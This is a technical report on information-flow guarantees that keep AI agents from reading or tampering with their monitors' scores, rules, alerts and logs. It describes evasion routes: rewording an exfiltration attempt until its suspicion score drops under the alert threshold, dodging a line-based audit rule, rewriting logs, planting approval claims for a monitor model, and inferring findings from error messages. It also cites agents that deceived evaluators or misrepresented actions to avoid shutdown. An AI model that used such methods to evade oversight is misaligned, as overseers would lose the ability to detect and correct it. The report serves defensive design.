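# Information-flow guarantees for separating oversight channels from AI agents

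## What oversight data are and why agents should not receive them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, ordinary software carries the action out, and the model reads the result, repeating these steps until the task ends. People who run agents usually monitor them by recording what they do, having a program or a person judge the record, and deciding in advance what should raise an alarm or stop the work. Oversight data are the information that this monitoring produces or relies on, including records, scores, alerts, and the rules behind them.

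Operators often want to prevent the agent from receiving or changing oversight data. An information-flow guarantee expresses this as a precise claim about which data in a system can influence which other data. Someone can test such a claim and sometimes prove it.

### Agents, tool calls and harnesses

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of a language-model agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In the paper's account of this loop, software assembles a prompt from the user's request, stored memory and descriptions of the available tools, and passes this list of messages to the model. The model returns text, which the software appends to the list. If the text includes a tool request, the software runs the tool and appends the result too. The software then sends the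 longer list back to the model, and the process repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit.

That list is the agent's context, meaning all the text the model has when it produces its next output. As long as nobody retrains the model during the run, new information about the monitor can reach the agent only through changes to the context.

A tool call is the request in the middle of the loop. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the model receives definitions of the tools and emits a structured call, the host executes the call, and the returned result may then shape the model's later reasoning. To open a file, for example, the model writes text that names a command and its arguments, and other software decides whether to run it.

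That other software is the harness, which builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Usage of the term varies a good deal. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) uses "harness" for the whole orchestration layer around one or more models, including planning and output checking. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, also counts monitoring as part of a "testing harness". Here, "harness" excludes monitoring, because the harness writes into the agent's context at every step and the monitor should never do so.

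Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, also finds no settled definition of the harness and divides it into eight components. Floridi warns that much of an agent's attack surface lies in the harness, and that some agents edit their own tools and configuration during a run. Such an agent may be able to edit the code that keeps it apart from its monitor.

A monitor is any program, model or person that observes the agent and judges its actions. Its rules differ from the operator's instructions to the agent. For example, "Do not push to the main branch" belongs in the agent's prompt so that the agent can follow it, while "Alert the reviewer if the agent opens a credentials file" belongs to the monitor and counts as oversight data.

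*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a recent reason to monitor agents. In August 2026 the institute reported that agents in one of its cyber security tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and made three changes before resuming them, including real-time monitoring of runs. Agents can go wrong like this through error or because an outsider has tricked them. AI control is the branch of safety work that also allows for the possibility that the agent itself has bad intentions.

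### An example system

The rest of this report illustrates the terms with a company that uses a coding agent to fix bugs. The agent's commands run in a container, an isolated environment that has its own files but shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. Everything else runs outside the container.

| Part | What it does | Oversight data it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Chooses actions; its commands run in the container | None, if the separation holds |
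| Harness | Builds prompts, runs tool calls, returns results | None |
| Log collector | Copies each tool call, its result and the container's network activity | Records |
| Monitor model | Reads the records and scores each action from 0 to 100 for suspicion | Its instructions, the scores |
| Alert store | Keeps every action that scores 70 or more | Alerts, the threshold |
| Human reviewer | Reads alerts and decides what to do | Notes and decisions |
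| Stop control | Pauses or ends the run | Stopping rules |

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to repair a failing test. The agent runs the test suite, reads the error, and then opens a file of deployment credentials, which the repair does not need. The log collector copies the command and its output. The monitor model gives the action a score of 82, above the alert threshold of 70, and an alert is saved in the store. The reviewer writes "possibly looking for a config value, keep watching" and lets the run continue. If the separation works, the only new information in the agent's context is the contents of the credentials file. The score, the threshold and the note stay in other processes, and the agent's next action is the same as it would have been without them.

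### Three different aims

Someone who asks for "hidden monitoring" may want to keep the agent from knowing that it is being watched, from learning the monitor's conclusions and rules, or from tampering with the records. People confuse these goals, but a design that achieves one can fail completely at the others.

The company could write in the agent's prompt that a reviewer watches every session. This reveals the monitoring but weakens no other protection, much as a shop can post a sign about its cameras without showing anyone the footage. Or the company could keep its log in a file where the agent can add lines but not change existing ones. This protects the records from tampering, but if the monitor model writes its scores to the same file and the agent can read it, the agent can see the findings.

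The opposite mistake is worse. Suppose the agent can't reach the alert store, but the log collector reads from a file inside the container. If the agent deletes the line about the credentials, the monitor model scores an incomplete record, and the score is useless even though it stays secret.

In computer security, keeping findings from the agent is called confidentiality, and keeping the agent from altering records is called integrity. Their relative importance depends on the kind of data. The agent already has its own commands in its context, so a plain copy of them reveals little, and these records mainly need integrity. A record of network activity can reveal more because it shows what the collector is able to see. Scores, thresholds and notes need both confidentiality and integrity.

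Hiding the existence of monitoring is the hardest of the three to promise. A model that has read about AI agents can guess that it is being monitored without receiving any data from the monitor, and no restriction on data flows can prevent that guess. An operator may still prefer not to disclose the monitoring, but a guarantee worth engineering has to concern findings, rules and records.

### Why the findings should stay out of reach

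One worry is that agents could use oversight data to evade oversight. The joint government guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD, 2026) warns that agents may behave differently during evaluations, and that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities and intentions. It also mentions agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down. An agent that behaves this way when it only suspects it is being watched would have far more information to act on if it could read the overseer's verdicts.

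The argument from search is stronger, I think most builders would agree, because it needs no bad intent.

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, points out that an agent that fails at a first attempt can plan again, try another tool or look for an unexpected route within the same run, which turns a test into a process of optimisation. The agent can use a monitor's score as another signal in that process. Suppose it wants to send a file to an outside server and sees that its first attempt scored 85, a reworded version 74 and a third version 66. The third attempt passes because it is below the threshold of 70, and the file is sent even though the agent has improved only its knowledge of the monitor.

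Rules lose value in the same way once they are known. Pirch and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent that people extend with add-ons called skills. Its security audit searches for calls to "eval", a function that runs text as program code. The audit catches only calls whose parentheses are on the same line and misses all other valid forms, so anyone who knows the rule can evade it by adding a line break.

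A fair objection is that the audit needed a better rule more than a secret one. Security engineers distrust protection that depends on nobody knowing the design, and Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the source code and the default log locations. The sensible approach is to design the monitor as if the agent knew roughly how it works, but still withhold particulars such as the threshold in force, the score of the last action, and the reviewer's current suspicion.

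### Silent monitoring

Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, described the requirement in November 2026 as "silent monitoring". The monitor collects records of the agent's actions, tool calls, network activity and surroundings through a one-way channel. It does not query the agent, change the agent's inputs or rewards (scores for a model's performance during training), or write findings to any storage the agent can access. Findings go by a separate route to a human evaluator and a protected evidence archive.

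In the example system, this means that the log collector copies data out of the container and passes nothing back in. The agent's prompts contain no scores, and the container's files do not include the alert store. The ban on queries matters because even a question from the monitor model, such as "Why did you open the credentials file?", would reveal to the agent what the monitor had noticed.

Keeping oversight data from agents depends largely on where each component runs. Lu puts the agents inside a sandbox, and puts the monitor, the evidence archive and the controls that block actions outside it, with a second containment boundary around everything. Lu trusts agents that help run the evaluation no more than the agent under test, and requires that neither be able to interfere with the monitor or its records. The same requirement would also apply to an AI assistant that summarises alerts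 for the reviewer, since that assistant is another agent.

Lu acknowledges that this pattern has a drawback, because findings that never reach the agent do not correct it. If the coding agent has honestly misread its instructions and is deleting files it should keep, the monitor model may detect the problem at once, but the agent will carry on until the reviewer or the stop control intervenes. An ordinary warning to the agent would be quicker and use fewer resources. More detailed monitoring also takes computation, storage and reviewers' time. Lu also cautions that the agent may still recognise that it is being monitored, so the controls must keep working even if it changes its behaviour to evade them.

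Evaluators can act on a finding without revealing it to the agent. Under Lu's pattern, a finding can lead to closer observation or a shutdown, and activity must stop if it could affect real systems or people outside the test, exceeds the agreed limits, or can no longer be adequately monitored. Otherwise, evaluators may prefer to keep watching. For example, if an agent breaks out of an inner sandbox but remains inside the outer boundary, they can learn whether it looks for another way out or recruits a second agent.

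That patience suits evaluation, which is what Lu wrote the pattern for. Lu contrasts this with deployment, where operators block or contain unsafe activity and have to do so at scale without being overwhelmed by false alarms. The company with the coding agent can adopt the one-way channel and the separate storage unchanged. The ban on changing the agent's inputs will be much harder to keep, because a blocked command comes back to the agent as an error message, which is an input.

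### Logs in current agents

Many existing agents fall well short even on the easier half of this problem, which is protecting logs from tampering. According to Pirch and colleagues, most agents keep their logs in a simple JSON text file without the protection that operating systems give their own logs, and malicious skills or tools can overwrite it.

The researchers tested this on four agents: OpenClaw, the security-focused IronClaw, the deliberately small Nanobot, and NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a sandbox. Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to a clean snapshot before every test. A monitor in the operating-system kernel checked for the forbidden event. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three tries. Log tampering succeeded against OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw and failed against Nanobot. The attacker only needed to send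 the agent messages over a chat channel and did not need access to the machine.

In another test, a malicious skill tried to read a private log file belonging to a different skill. It succeeded on three of the agents, and the test did not apply to IronClaw. An operator who stored alerts in a similar place could not count on keeping them from the agent.

Pirch and colleagues attribute such failures to a shared trust domain. In many of these systems, the model, tools, memory and file access all run at the same privilege level, with nothing beneath them to enforce a boundary. NemoClaw's result shows that sandboxing the whole agent is not enough to protect its log.

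The finding applies only partly to the example system. The study excludes coding agents, on the grounds that their tools and privileges are more tightly controlled. Its attackers are outsiders who manipulate an agent, whereas AI control also considers an agent acting on its own. The second difference matters less than it seems, because if a stranger's chat message can lead an agent to rewrite its log, the agent has the means to do so without being manipulated.

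### Official guidance

Governments have begun to address the integrity of logs. On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (CISA, 2026). One of its recommendations is very close to the requirement for records: "Isolate agents into enclaves with no write access to logs". The agencies also recommend that a human review any request to delete logs or audit records before it goes through, and that several independent monitoring systems check agents' reports against system logs.

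The guide illustrates the danger with an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. In another scenario, an attacker acts through a procurement agent's trusted identity without touching the logs. The audit trail looks legitimate because every entry did come from that agent. Write protection keeps a record as it was first written, but it doesn't ensure that the record shows who was behind an action.

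The guide gives little advice on confidentiality. ASD and its partners tell operators to stop agents from writing to logs, but do not tell them to keep alerts, scores or detection rules from the agent. Some of the advice even works against confidentiality. The agencies recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when unexpected behaviour emerges, which is a reasonable way to limit damage. But a coding agent that loses network access one step after opening a credentials file can probably infer what the monitor concluded.

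## Deciding which information flows to allow

When the harness returns an error for a blocked command, the agent learns something about its monitor. The company has to decide whether to allow this information flow before it chooses a tool to control it. Such decisions make up a policy, which lists what data may influence what. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) points out that a policy only specifies requirements, which encryption, digital signatures or memory protection might each enforce. A company that chooses a sandbox first will end up with whatever policy the sandbox implements.

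### Labels and the order between them

File permissions are not enough to express the policy, because they control who opens a file but not what happens to copies. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives the example of Tom, who lets Dick read a private file but does not let Harry read it. Dick then uses a text editor that Harry has tampered with, and the editor copies the file to a place where Harry can read it. In the company, an AI assistant could similarly leak alerts to the coding agent by summarising them in a ticket that the agent later opens.

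Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), attached the restriction to the data. Each piece of data carries a label, a tag that says how secret or how trustworthy it is. Denning's model has three parts:

- a finite set of labels;
- a "may flow to" relation, where A → B means that data labelled A may affect data labelled B;
- a join, written A ⊕ B, which gives the label of anything computed from A and B together.

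Denning derived the properties of these parts from what flow means. Every label may flow to itself. If A → B and B → C, then A → C, since otherwise a program could do in two steps what the policy forbids in one. If two labels may flow to each other, one of them is redundant.

If values a and b have labels A and B, any result computed from them gets the join of A and B, which has to be the least restrictive label that both may flow to. The sum a + b reveals a whenever b is zero, so the result needs at least as much protection as a. But if a and b may each flow to the same place, their combination may go there too. With a lowest label for public constants, these conditions produce a lattice, an ordering in which any group of labels has exactly one least label above it and one greatest label below it. Data combined from any number of sources therefore has one correct label.

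Denning also showed that data can flow through an instruction that never runs. If b starts at a nonzero value, anyone who sees b after the statement "if a = 0 then b := 0" knows whether a was zero, even if the assignment did not happen. Likewise, an agent that gets an error whenever its score reaches 70 learns that its score is below 70 when no error comes.

### One rule for secrecy, another for integrity

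David Bell and Leonard LaPadula applied labels to military secrecy in the 1970s, giving levels to programs as well as files. McLean restates their two main rules in *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985). A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's. It may add to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's. The second rule stops the tampered editor, because a program running at the secret level cannot write to a public file.

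The rules are based on the worst case. As Sandhu explains, without knowing what a program does, one has to assume that everything it reads may flow into everything it writes. This is sensible for a language model, whose output may depend on any part of its context.

In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect integrity. Under his strict policy, a program may read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and modify only data no more trustworthy than itself. Data can therefore flow only to places that are equally or less trusted.

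Two levels of each kind are enough for a first policy. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the same pairs for AI agents, in which public may flow to secret and trusted may flow to untrusted. In the example system, "public" means only that the agent may see the data. The deployment credentials are public in this sense, so a separate policy has to protect them from outsiders.

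### Why neither side may send anything to the other

The agent's data are public and untrusted. Oversight data are secret and trusted. When labels have two components, a flow is permitted only if both components permit it:

(s₁, i₁) → (s₂, i₂) exactly when s₁ → s₂ and i₁ → i₂.

| Flow | Secrecy | Integrity | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent to oversight | Public → secret: permitted | Untrusted → trusted: forbidden | Forbidden |
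| Oversight to agent | Secret → public: forbidden | Trusted → untrusted: permitted | Forbidden |

The two labels are incomparable, meaning that information may not flow in either direction between them. Secrecy rules alone would let the monitor watch the agent, and integrity rules alone would let the reviewer instruct it, but the two sets of rules together forbid both. Sandhu works through the same four combinations and finds that a program high in both secrecy and integrity can neither read nor write a file low in both. Using a single high-or-low label for both purposes does not help, since programs could then read and write only files at their own level.

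The product of the two orders has two more labels. Data labelled "public, trusted", such as the operator's instructions, may flow to either side. The label "secret, untrusted" is the join of the two sides' labels, so it is the correct label for anything that mixes the agent's text with oversight data. Data from either side may flow into data with this label, but nothing with this label may flow back to either side.

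Monitoring needs endorsement, a deliberate decision to accept untrusted data for a trusted use. Intervention needs declassification, a deliberate and limited release of secret data to a less privileged party. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, treats these as one operation applied to different halves of a label that records the data's integrity and secrecy. Endorsement weakens only the integrity guarantee, and declassification weakens only the secrecy guarantee.

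A system that allows either kind of exception no longer satisfies plain noninterference, the property that changing protected inputs changes nothing a given observer can see. The policy should therefore name each exception and keep the list short.

Strict integrity rules also reduce the useful work an agent completes when they apply inside its own task. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) enforced secrecy and integrity on an agent's plans to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 53% to 29%, mainly because the checks rejected plans that passed untrusted tool output to more trusted actions. The company can avoid most of that loss because the agent's whole working environment has one label and the rules apply only where data cross to or from the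 oversight side.

### Endorse before adding secrecy

An agent's command could reach the monitor by two routes. The collector could store the command as secret and untrusted, which needs no exception, and endorse it later. The second, safer route is to endorse the command while it is still public and then move it to the secret side.

Under a rule that Cecchetti and colleagues call transparent endorsement, a program may endorse information (treat it as trusted) only if its provider could have seen it. Their example is a password checker that compares an untrusted guess with the stored password and releases a yes or no. If faulty code passes in the stored password as the guess, an attacker can get in without knowing the password. Earlier security-checking languages accepted such a program.

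A monitor that blocks commands works much like that checker, with the command as the guess, the monitor's rule as the password and the block as the answer. Suppose the collector accidentally copies reviewers' notes into the folder that holds the agent's output, then endorses the whole folder. The monitor model will score the agent on words the agent never wrote. Endorsing only data still labelled public would catch the mistake.

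The matching rule for releases, robust declassification, forbids an untrusted party from influencing what gets released or when. According to *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026), the two rules together forbid values an adversary has tampered with in this way from affecting secrecy or integrity. The company in the example system should therefore never endorse or declassify anything labelled both secret and untrusted.

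Robust declassification does not fit monitoring well, because the agent's own command triggers the block. Endorsing the command first satisfies the formal rule, but the agent can still choose commands to learn from the answers. How much it learns depends on the form of the release.

Steven Lipner's older lattice for commercial data processing, as Sandhu describes it, also needed exceptions. Every program may append to the audit trail, but only system managers may read it. Since the least trusted program can write to the trail, it has to carry an untrusted label. Logging then needs no exception, but a manager who acts on the log is endorsing it. Lipner also had to let system-control programs break the secrecy rule by writing to lower levels.

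### A policy for the coding agent

The harness belongs on the agent's side, since anything it receives could end up in the agent's context. Putting each flow through the two-part comparison gives the company this policy:

| Source | Destination | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's task, operator's instructions | Agent | Allowed | Public, trusted data may go to either side |
| Agent's tool calls | Harness, container | Allowed | Same label |
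| Tool output, ordinary error messages | Agent | Allowed | They contain no oversight data |
| Tool calls, results, network activity | Log collector | Specially released: endorsement | The company trusts the copy, not the truth of its contents |
| Collector's receipts, errors, retry requests | Harness, container | Forbidden | They could show what the collector sees |
| Files that both sides can write | Either side | Forbidden | Data would flow both ways; the collector takes copies instead |
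| Records, monitor's instructions | Monitor model | Allowed | Both are on the oversight side |
| Scores | Alert store | Allowed if the company trusts the monitor model | The model has read the agent's text |
| Records, instructions, scores, alerts, threshold | Agent, harness, container | Forbidden | Secret to public |
| Monitor model's questions | Agent | Forbidden | A question shows what the monitor noticed |
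| Alerts | Reviewer | Allowed | Same label |
| Reviewer's notes, decisions, stopping rules | Alert store, stop control | Allowed | Same label |
| Reviewer's comments | Agent | Forbidden | Free text can reveal any finding |
| Reviewer's comments | Engineer who writes the prompts | Specially released: declassification | The next prompt may repeat them |
| Pause or end signal | Harness | Specially released: declassification | Intervention needs it; the signal carries no explanation |
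| Error for a blocked command | Agent | Specially released: declassification | The wording is the same for every block |
| Agent's finished fix | Company's code | Specially released: endorsement | An engineer reviews it first |

The ban on receipts follows a precaution in MITRE's report, which generally requires that a program not learn whether its call to another program succeeded. For example, an agent that gets a "log full" error learns something about the collector.

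The ban on reviewers' comments is stricter than the Bell-LaPadula model. As Sandhu notes, that model's rule against writing to lower levels applies to programs and not to people, who are trusted not to leak. That trust is more reasonable for an officer guarding military secrets than for a reviewer, who may reveal a finding just by giving the agent helpful advice.

### One oversight label or several

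A company could give rules, alerts and notes separate labels. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, combined secrecy levels with need-to-know categories. Data may flow only to a place that holds all of the data's categories. An assistant that summarises alerts could then hold the "alerts" category without the "rules" category.

There is a good case for making rules more secret than alerts, because a leaked alert reveals one verdict, while a leaked rule helps predict many. But the monitor model computes every score from its instructions, so under Denning's join each alert inherits the secrecy of the rules and must be declassified to receive a lower label. Enough alerts would also reveal roughly where the threshold lies.

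For a system this small, it is better to start with one oversight label and add a category when a component needs one kind of data but should not see another. Real lattices use few of their possible labels. Sandhu reports a military example that uses 21 of 1,024, and Lipner's design used nine of 192.

Reader lists are an alternative to levels. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks agents' tool calls to guard against prompt injection and data leaks. The system gives each piece of data a set of permitted readers and a trust level. When data are combined, only readers on every list may read the result, which takes the lowest trust level. With reader lists, the company could restrict an oversight note to its reviewer without creating a new category.

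### Whether to trust the monitor model

Endorsing a record as a faithful copy does not make its contents safe to read. The agent might claim in a code comment that a manager approved access to the credentials. The collector copies the comment without being affected by it, but the monitor model may treat the claim as true and lower the score.

Under Biba's low-water mark policy, a program's integrity falls to that of the least trustworthy data it has read. If the monitor model followed this policy and the agent's text kept its untrusted label, the monitor's scores would become untrusted as soon as it read the first record. MITRE's report calls the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable", since a program can lose the ability to change files it needs and recover only by starting again. Biba's looser "ring" policy lets a trusted program read anything but makes it responsible for checking what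 it reads, which is how most monitoring has to work.

A language model is poorly suited to deciding which information flows to allow. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that a model guarding another model can reduce successful attacks but cannot guarantee to stop them if both read the same mixed text. Some designs use a model for this anyway. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a defence against privacy leaks, uses a separate language-model call to decide whether an agent's proposed output draws on protected records, so its protection depends on that call being correct.

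Labels don't establish whether a score is accurate. Purdue University's *CS590U Access Control*, a set of lecture slides, explains that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can produce bad data without reading anything. The company can reasonably trust a simple collector to copy text, and it can treat a high score as a reason for the reviewer to look at an action. A low score should not delete a record or lift a restriction, and the reviewer should also sample low-scoring actions, since a missed alert leaves no entry in the alert store. If a score can stop the run automatically, the monitor model is part of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

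### Forgotten flows and wrong defaults

Suppose the company keeps the monitor model's instructions in the same code repository as its product. Each run starts by copying the repository into the container, where every file is public by default. While searching for the failing test, the agent finds the instructions and the threshold. This breaks no rule, and a proof that data labelled secret never reach the agent would still be correct, because these files were labelled public. The agent's fix could also change the instructions, and an engineer who missed the edit would install the changed version in the monitor.

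According to MITRE's report, its protection holds only to the extent that integrity levels are assigned properly. McLean, in *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987), used an imaginary computer called System Z to show how badly labels can fail. Whenever a program requests access to anything, System Z lowers every label to the minimum and grants the request. Each resulting state satisfies Bell and LaPadula's definition of security, yet every program can read everything. A policy therefore also has to specify who may change labels, and nothing on the agent's side should be able to change them.

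In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, a tool result without a label counts as "unknown", with no assumed place in the order of labels. When a check depends on the missing label, a registered procedure must supply it or the system refuses the call. For oversight data, anything unlabelled should count as secret and untrusted until a person decides otherwise, because a mistaken "secret" label blocks some work and so gets noticed and fixed, while a mistaken "public" label leaks data without anyone noticing.

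Finding flows that nobody listed is harder. Bhattarai and Vu limit their guarantee to the tools their system controls and the channels it labels, and a flow missing from the company's table is not checked. The company can list what each component and person reads and writes, including dashboards, backups and software updates. It can then draw the allowed flows as arrows, leave out the special releases, and look for any path between the alert store and the agent. For example, a path exists if the engineer who writes the agent's prompts can open the alert dashboard.

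## Defining separation as noninterference

The company's policy forbids scores, alerts and notes from flowing to the agent. To check a system against that policy, the company needs a definition of "flow" that also covers routes nobody thought to list. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines flow only by what users see. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. Other methods traced every route data might take, and Goguen and Meseguer objected that this left analysts with many cases that could never occur.

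### Deleting the protected inputs

Goguen and Meseguer treat a system as a machine that moves from state to state. Users, who can be people or programs, issue commands. One function gives the next state after each command, and another gives the output that each user sees in a given state.

Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after the sequence of commands w, and purge(w, G) for the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group G′ when

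out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in G′. In the example system, G is the oversight side and G′ is the agent's side.

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) describes the same test as an experiment. After some history of commands, the agent issues one more command and reads the result, hoping to learn what others did earlier. The system is secure if no such experiment can distinguish the full history from the purged one.

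Suppose a simple harness accepts two commands. The agent can issue read(file), and the monitor can issue score(n), which stores n as the last score. The company's policy forbids the harness from receiving scores, so accepting score(n) is already a mistake. If the file exists, the harness returns its contents. If the file is missing, it returns the error "not found (last score n)", which includes the score because a programmer added it for debugging.

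In one short history, the agent reads the credentials file, the monitor sends a score of 82, and the agent tries to read notes.txt, which does not exist. The agent sees "not found (last score 82)". If the monitor's command were deleted, the agent would see "not found (last score none)". The two outputs differ, so the monitor interferes with the agent. The outputs would have matched if notes.txt had existed, but a single failing sequence is enough to break the guarantee.

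The definition covers every sequence of commands the agent could issue, so it requires no assumption about how the model chooses them. A smarter or malicious model would still choose from the same set of sequences.

The definition can also protect records. Goguen and Meseguer let a policy apply to specific commands rather than everything a group does. The company can therefore require that the agent's commands for editing or deleting log entries do not interfere with the reviewer. The agent's tool calls still reach the log, but the reviewer must see the same log as if the agent had never tried to edit or delete entries.

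### Comparing two runs

An equivalent test compares two runs in which the agent issues the same commands but the oversight side issues different ones. The agent must see the same outputs in both. If deleting the oversight commands never changes what the agent sees, both runs match the same purged run and therefore each other. Conversely, purging is the case where the oversight side issues no commands in one of the runs. The tiny harness also fails this test, since scores of 82 and 15 produce different errors.

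The two-run version is easier to extend to data that are present from the start. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the 1982 model assumes that the starting state contains nothing sensitive and that information enters only through commands. The company's alert threshold breaks these assumptions because the system loads it before the run begins, so purging commands does not remove it. A tester can instead start one run with a threshold of 70 and the other with 50. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a requirement of this kind called observational determinism. If two runs start in states that look the same to an observer, they must keep looking the same to that observer.

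The two tests are equivalent only if the tester may leave out all the oversight commands. Suppose the programmer replaces the score in the error with the word "logged", which appears whenever the monitor has sent at least one score. A second repair removes the bracketed text.

| What the monitor sent | Original error | After the first repair | After the second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 82 | not found (last score 82) | not found (logged) | not found |
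| Score of 15 | not found (last score 15) | not found (logged) | not found |
| Nothing | not found (last score none) | not found | not found |

After the first repair, the agent sees the same error whatever the monitor concludes, so it can't learn the monitor's conclusions, and a test that varies only the scores shows no difference. The error still reveals that a monitor exists. Detecting that leak requires a second test, which compares what the agent sees with and without monitoring. The second repair passes both tests.

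A company that tells its agent about the monitoring needs only the weaker guarantee, but it must test that guarantee with content that varies widely enough. If a tester compares only different wordings of one alert, the test will miss an error message that reveals the number of open alerts, because that number stays the same. The comparison must also include runs in which the monitor finds nothing wrong.

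### Sampled outputs

A language model samples its output, so two runs can differ even when nothing about the monitor has changed. For such systems, noninterference compares probabilities. Let O be everything the agent observes during a run, and let d and d′ be any two sets of oversight data. With the task and everything else held fixed, the requirement is

P(O = o | d) = P(O = o | d′) for every possible observation o.

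It is not enough for each observation to be possible under both inputs. Suppose a harness returns "try again" for 90% of calls after a high score and 10% after a low one. Either response can follow either score, but if the two scores were equally likely beforehand, an agent that sees "try again" can be 90% sure its score is high.

Exact equality is hard to achieve in a real system, so a usable definition allows a small difference. Total variation distance measures it as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions, P and Q, give to the same set of observations A:

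TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition of this form for secrets that leave through an agent's tool calls and final answer. It requires the distance to stay below a chosen limit for every context and every pair of secrets. To apply the definition to oversight data, the company has to treat the monitor's findings as the secret and the agent as the observer. The comparison uses raw bytes, so an encoded or paraphrased score counts as much as one in plain digits. Li and colleagues use this definition as a yardstick and do not claim that their own system meets it.

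The distance has a direct meaning for someone trying to guess the oversight data. Suppose the limit is e, and the observer must choose between two equally likely inputs, such as a score of 15 and a score of 82. Let P and Q be the distributions of observations under the first and second input. A guessing strategy picks a set A of observations after which the observer guesses the first input, and guesses the second input otherwise. The chance of being right is

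½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)) ≤ ½ + e/2.

With e = 0.01, the observer guesses correctly at most 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

A harness that hides the score perfectly in 99% of runs and prints it in full in the other 1% also has a distance of 0.01, so that figure can sound safer than it is. The limit must also cover the whole run. If it applies to each step separately, the distances can add up, and 100 steps at 0.01 each could allow a total distance of 1, where the observer may be right every time. Distances can also add up across runs if the observer carries information from one run to the next.

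### Runs that never finish

Termination-insensitive noninterference allows oversight data to affect whether a program finishes. If two runs differ only in their oversight data and both finish, their outputs must match, but one may hang while the other finishes. Termination-sensitive noninterference also forbids that difference.

Many checking tools enforce only the insensitive version, because the sensitive one requires either a difficult proof that programs finish or a ban on loops that depend on secrets. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues showed in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that a program that produces output along the way can leak more than one bit per run by hanging, contrary to what defenders of the insensitive version often argue. If the secret is a score, their example program counts up from 0, prints each number, and enters an endless loop when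 the number equals the score. An observer who sees the count stop at 82 knows that the score is 82. Established tools, including Jif and the SPARK Examiner, accept such a program.

Askarov and colleagues also proved that an attacker can do no better than this kind of counting. A long random secret, such as an encryption key, is therefore safe in practice because counting to it would take too long. The result does not protect scores, which have only 101 possible values.

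Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, extend the insensitive version to programs that sample from a language model, using their formal model of agent programs, the LLMbda calculus. Under their definition, two inputs may produce different distributions of finished results only if the probability of never finishing could account for the difference. The distance between the two distributions is then at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing. For example, if 2% of runs hang after a low score and 4% after a high one, the distance is at most 0.03. If every run finishes, the distributions must be equal.

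The company should choose the termination-sensitive version. If its harness puts a time limit on tool calls, a hang on the oversight side becomes a timeout error that the agent can read in its context. The company should treat crashes with the same care, because Askarov and colleagues found that a program can leak just as much by crashing as by looping forever.

### Allowing flow through named components

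Strict noninterference would forbid even a pause signal, since pausing a run changes what the agent sees. Rushby met the same difficulty in a device that encrypts network messages. A component called Red receives unencrypted messages. It sends their bodies through an encryption unit, Crypto, and their headers, which the network must be able to read, through a Bypass. Another component, Black, reassembles the messages and sends them out. Forbidding Red to interfere with Black is too strict, because everything Black handles comes from Red. But if the policy simply allowed interference, Red could send Black unencrypted bodies directly.

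A channel-control policy permits flow only through named components. Computer scientists also call such policies intransitive. For example, Red may influence Crypto and Crypto may influence Black, but Red may not influence Black directly. Rushby proves that transitive policies are exactly the ones that ordered labels can express. The company's labels alone define a transitive policy, but its special releases make the full policy intransitive.

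Rushby defines security for these policies by changing what purging deletes, following earlier work by Haigh and Young. The purge keeps an oversight command if later commands from permitted components could have carried its influence to the agent, and deletes it otherwise. Suppose the monitor sends a score of 82 and the agent then tries to read a missing file. No permitted component has acted in between, so the purge deletes the score, and the agent must get the same error as it would without the score. If the stop control pauses the run after the score arrives, the purge keeps the score, because the score may have caused the pause.

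This definition restricts where information can flow but not how much can flow there. A stop control that attached the entire alert store to its pause signal would still satisfy the definition. Rushby treats the behaviour of the named components as a separate problem.

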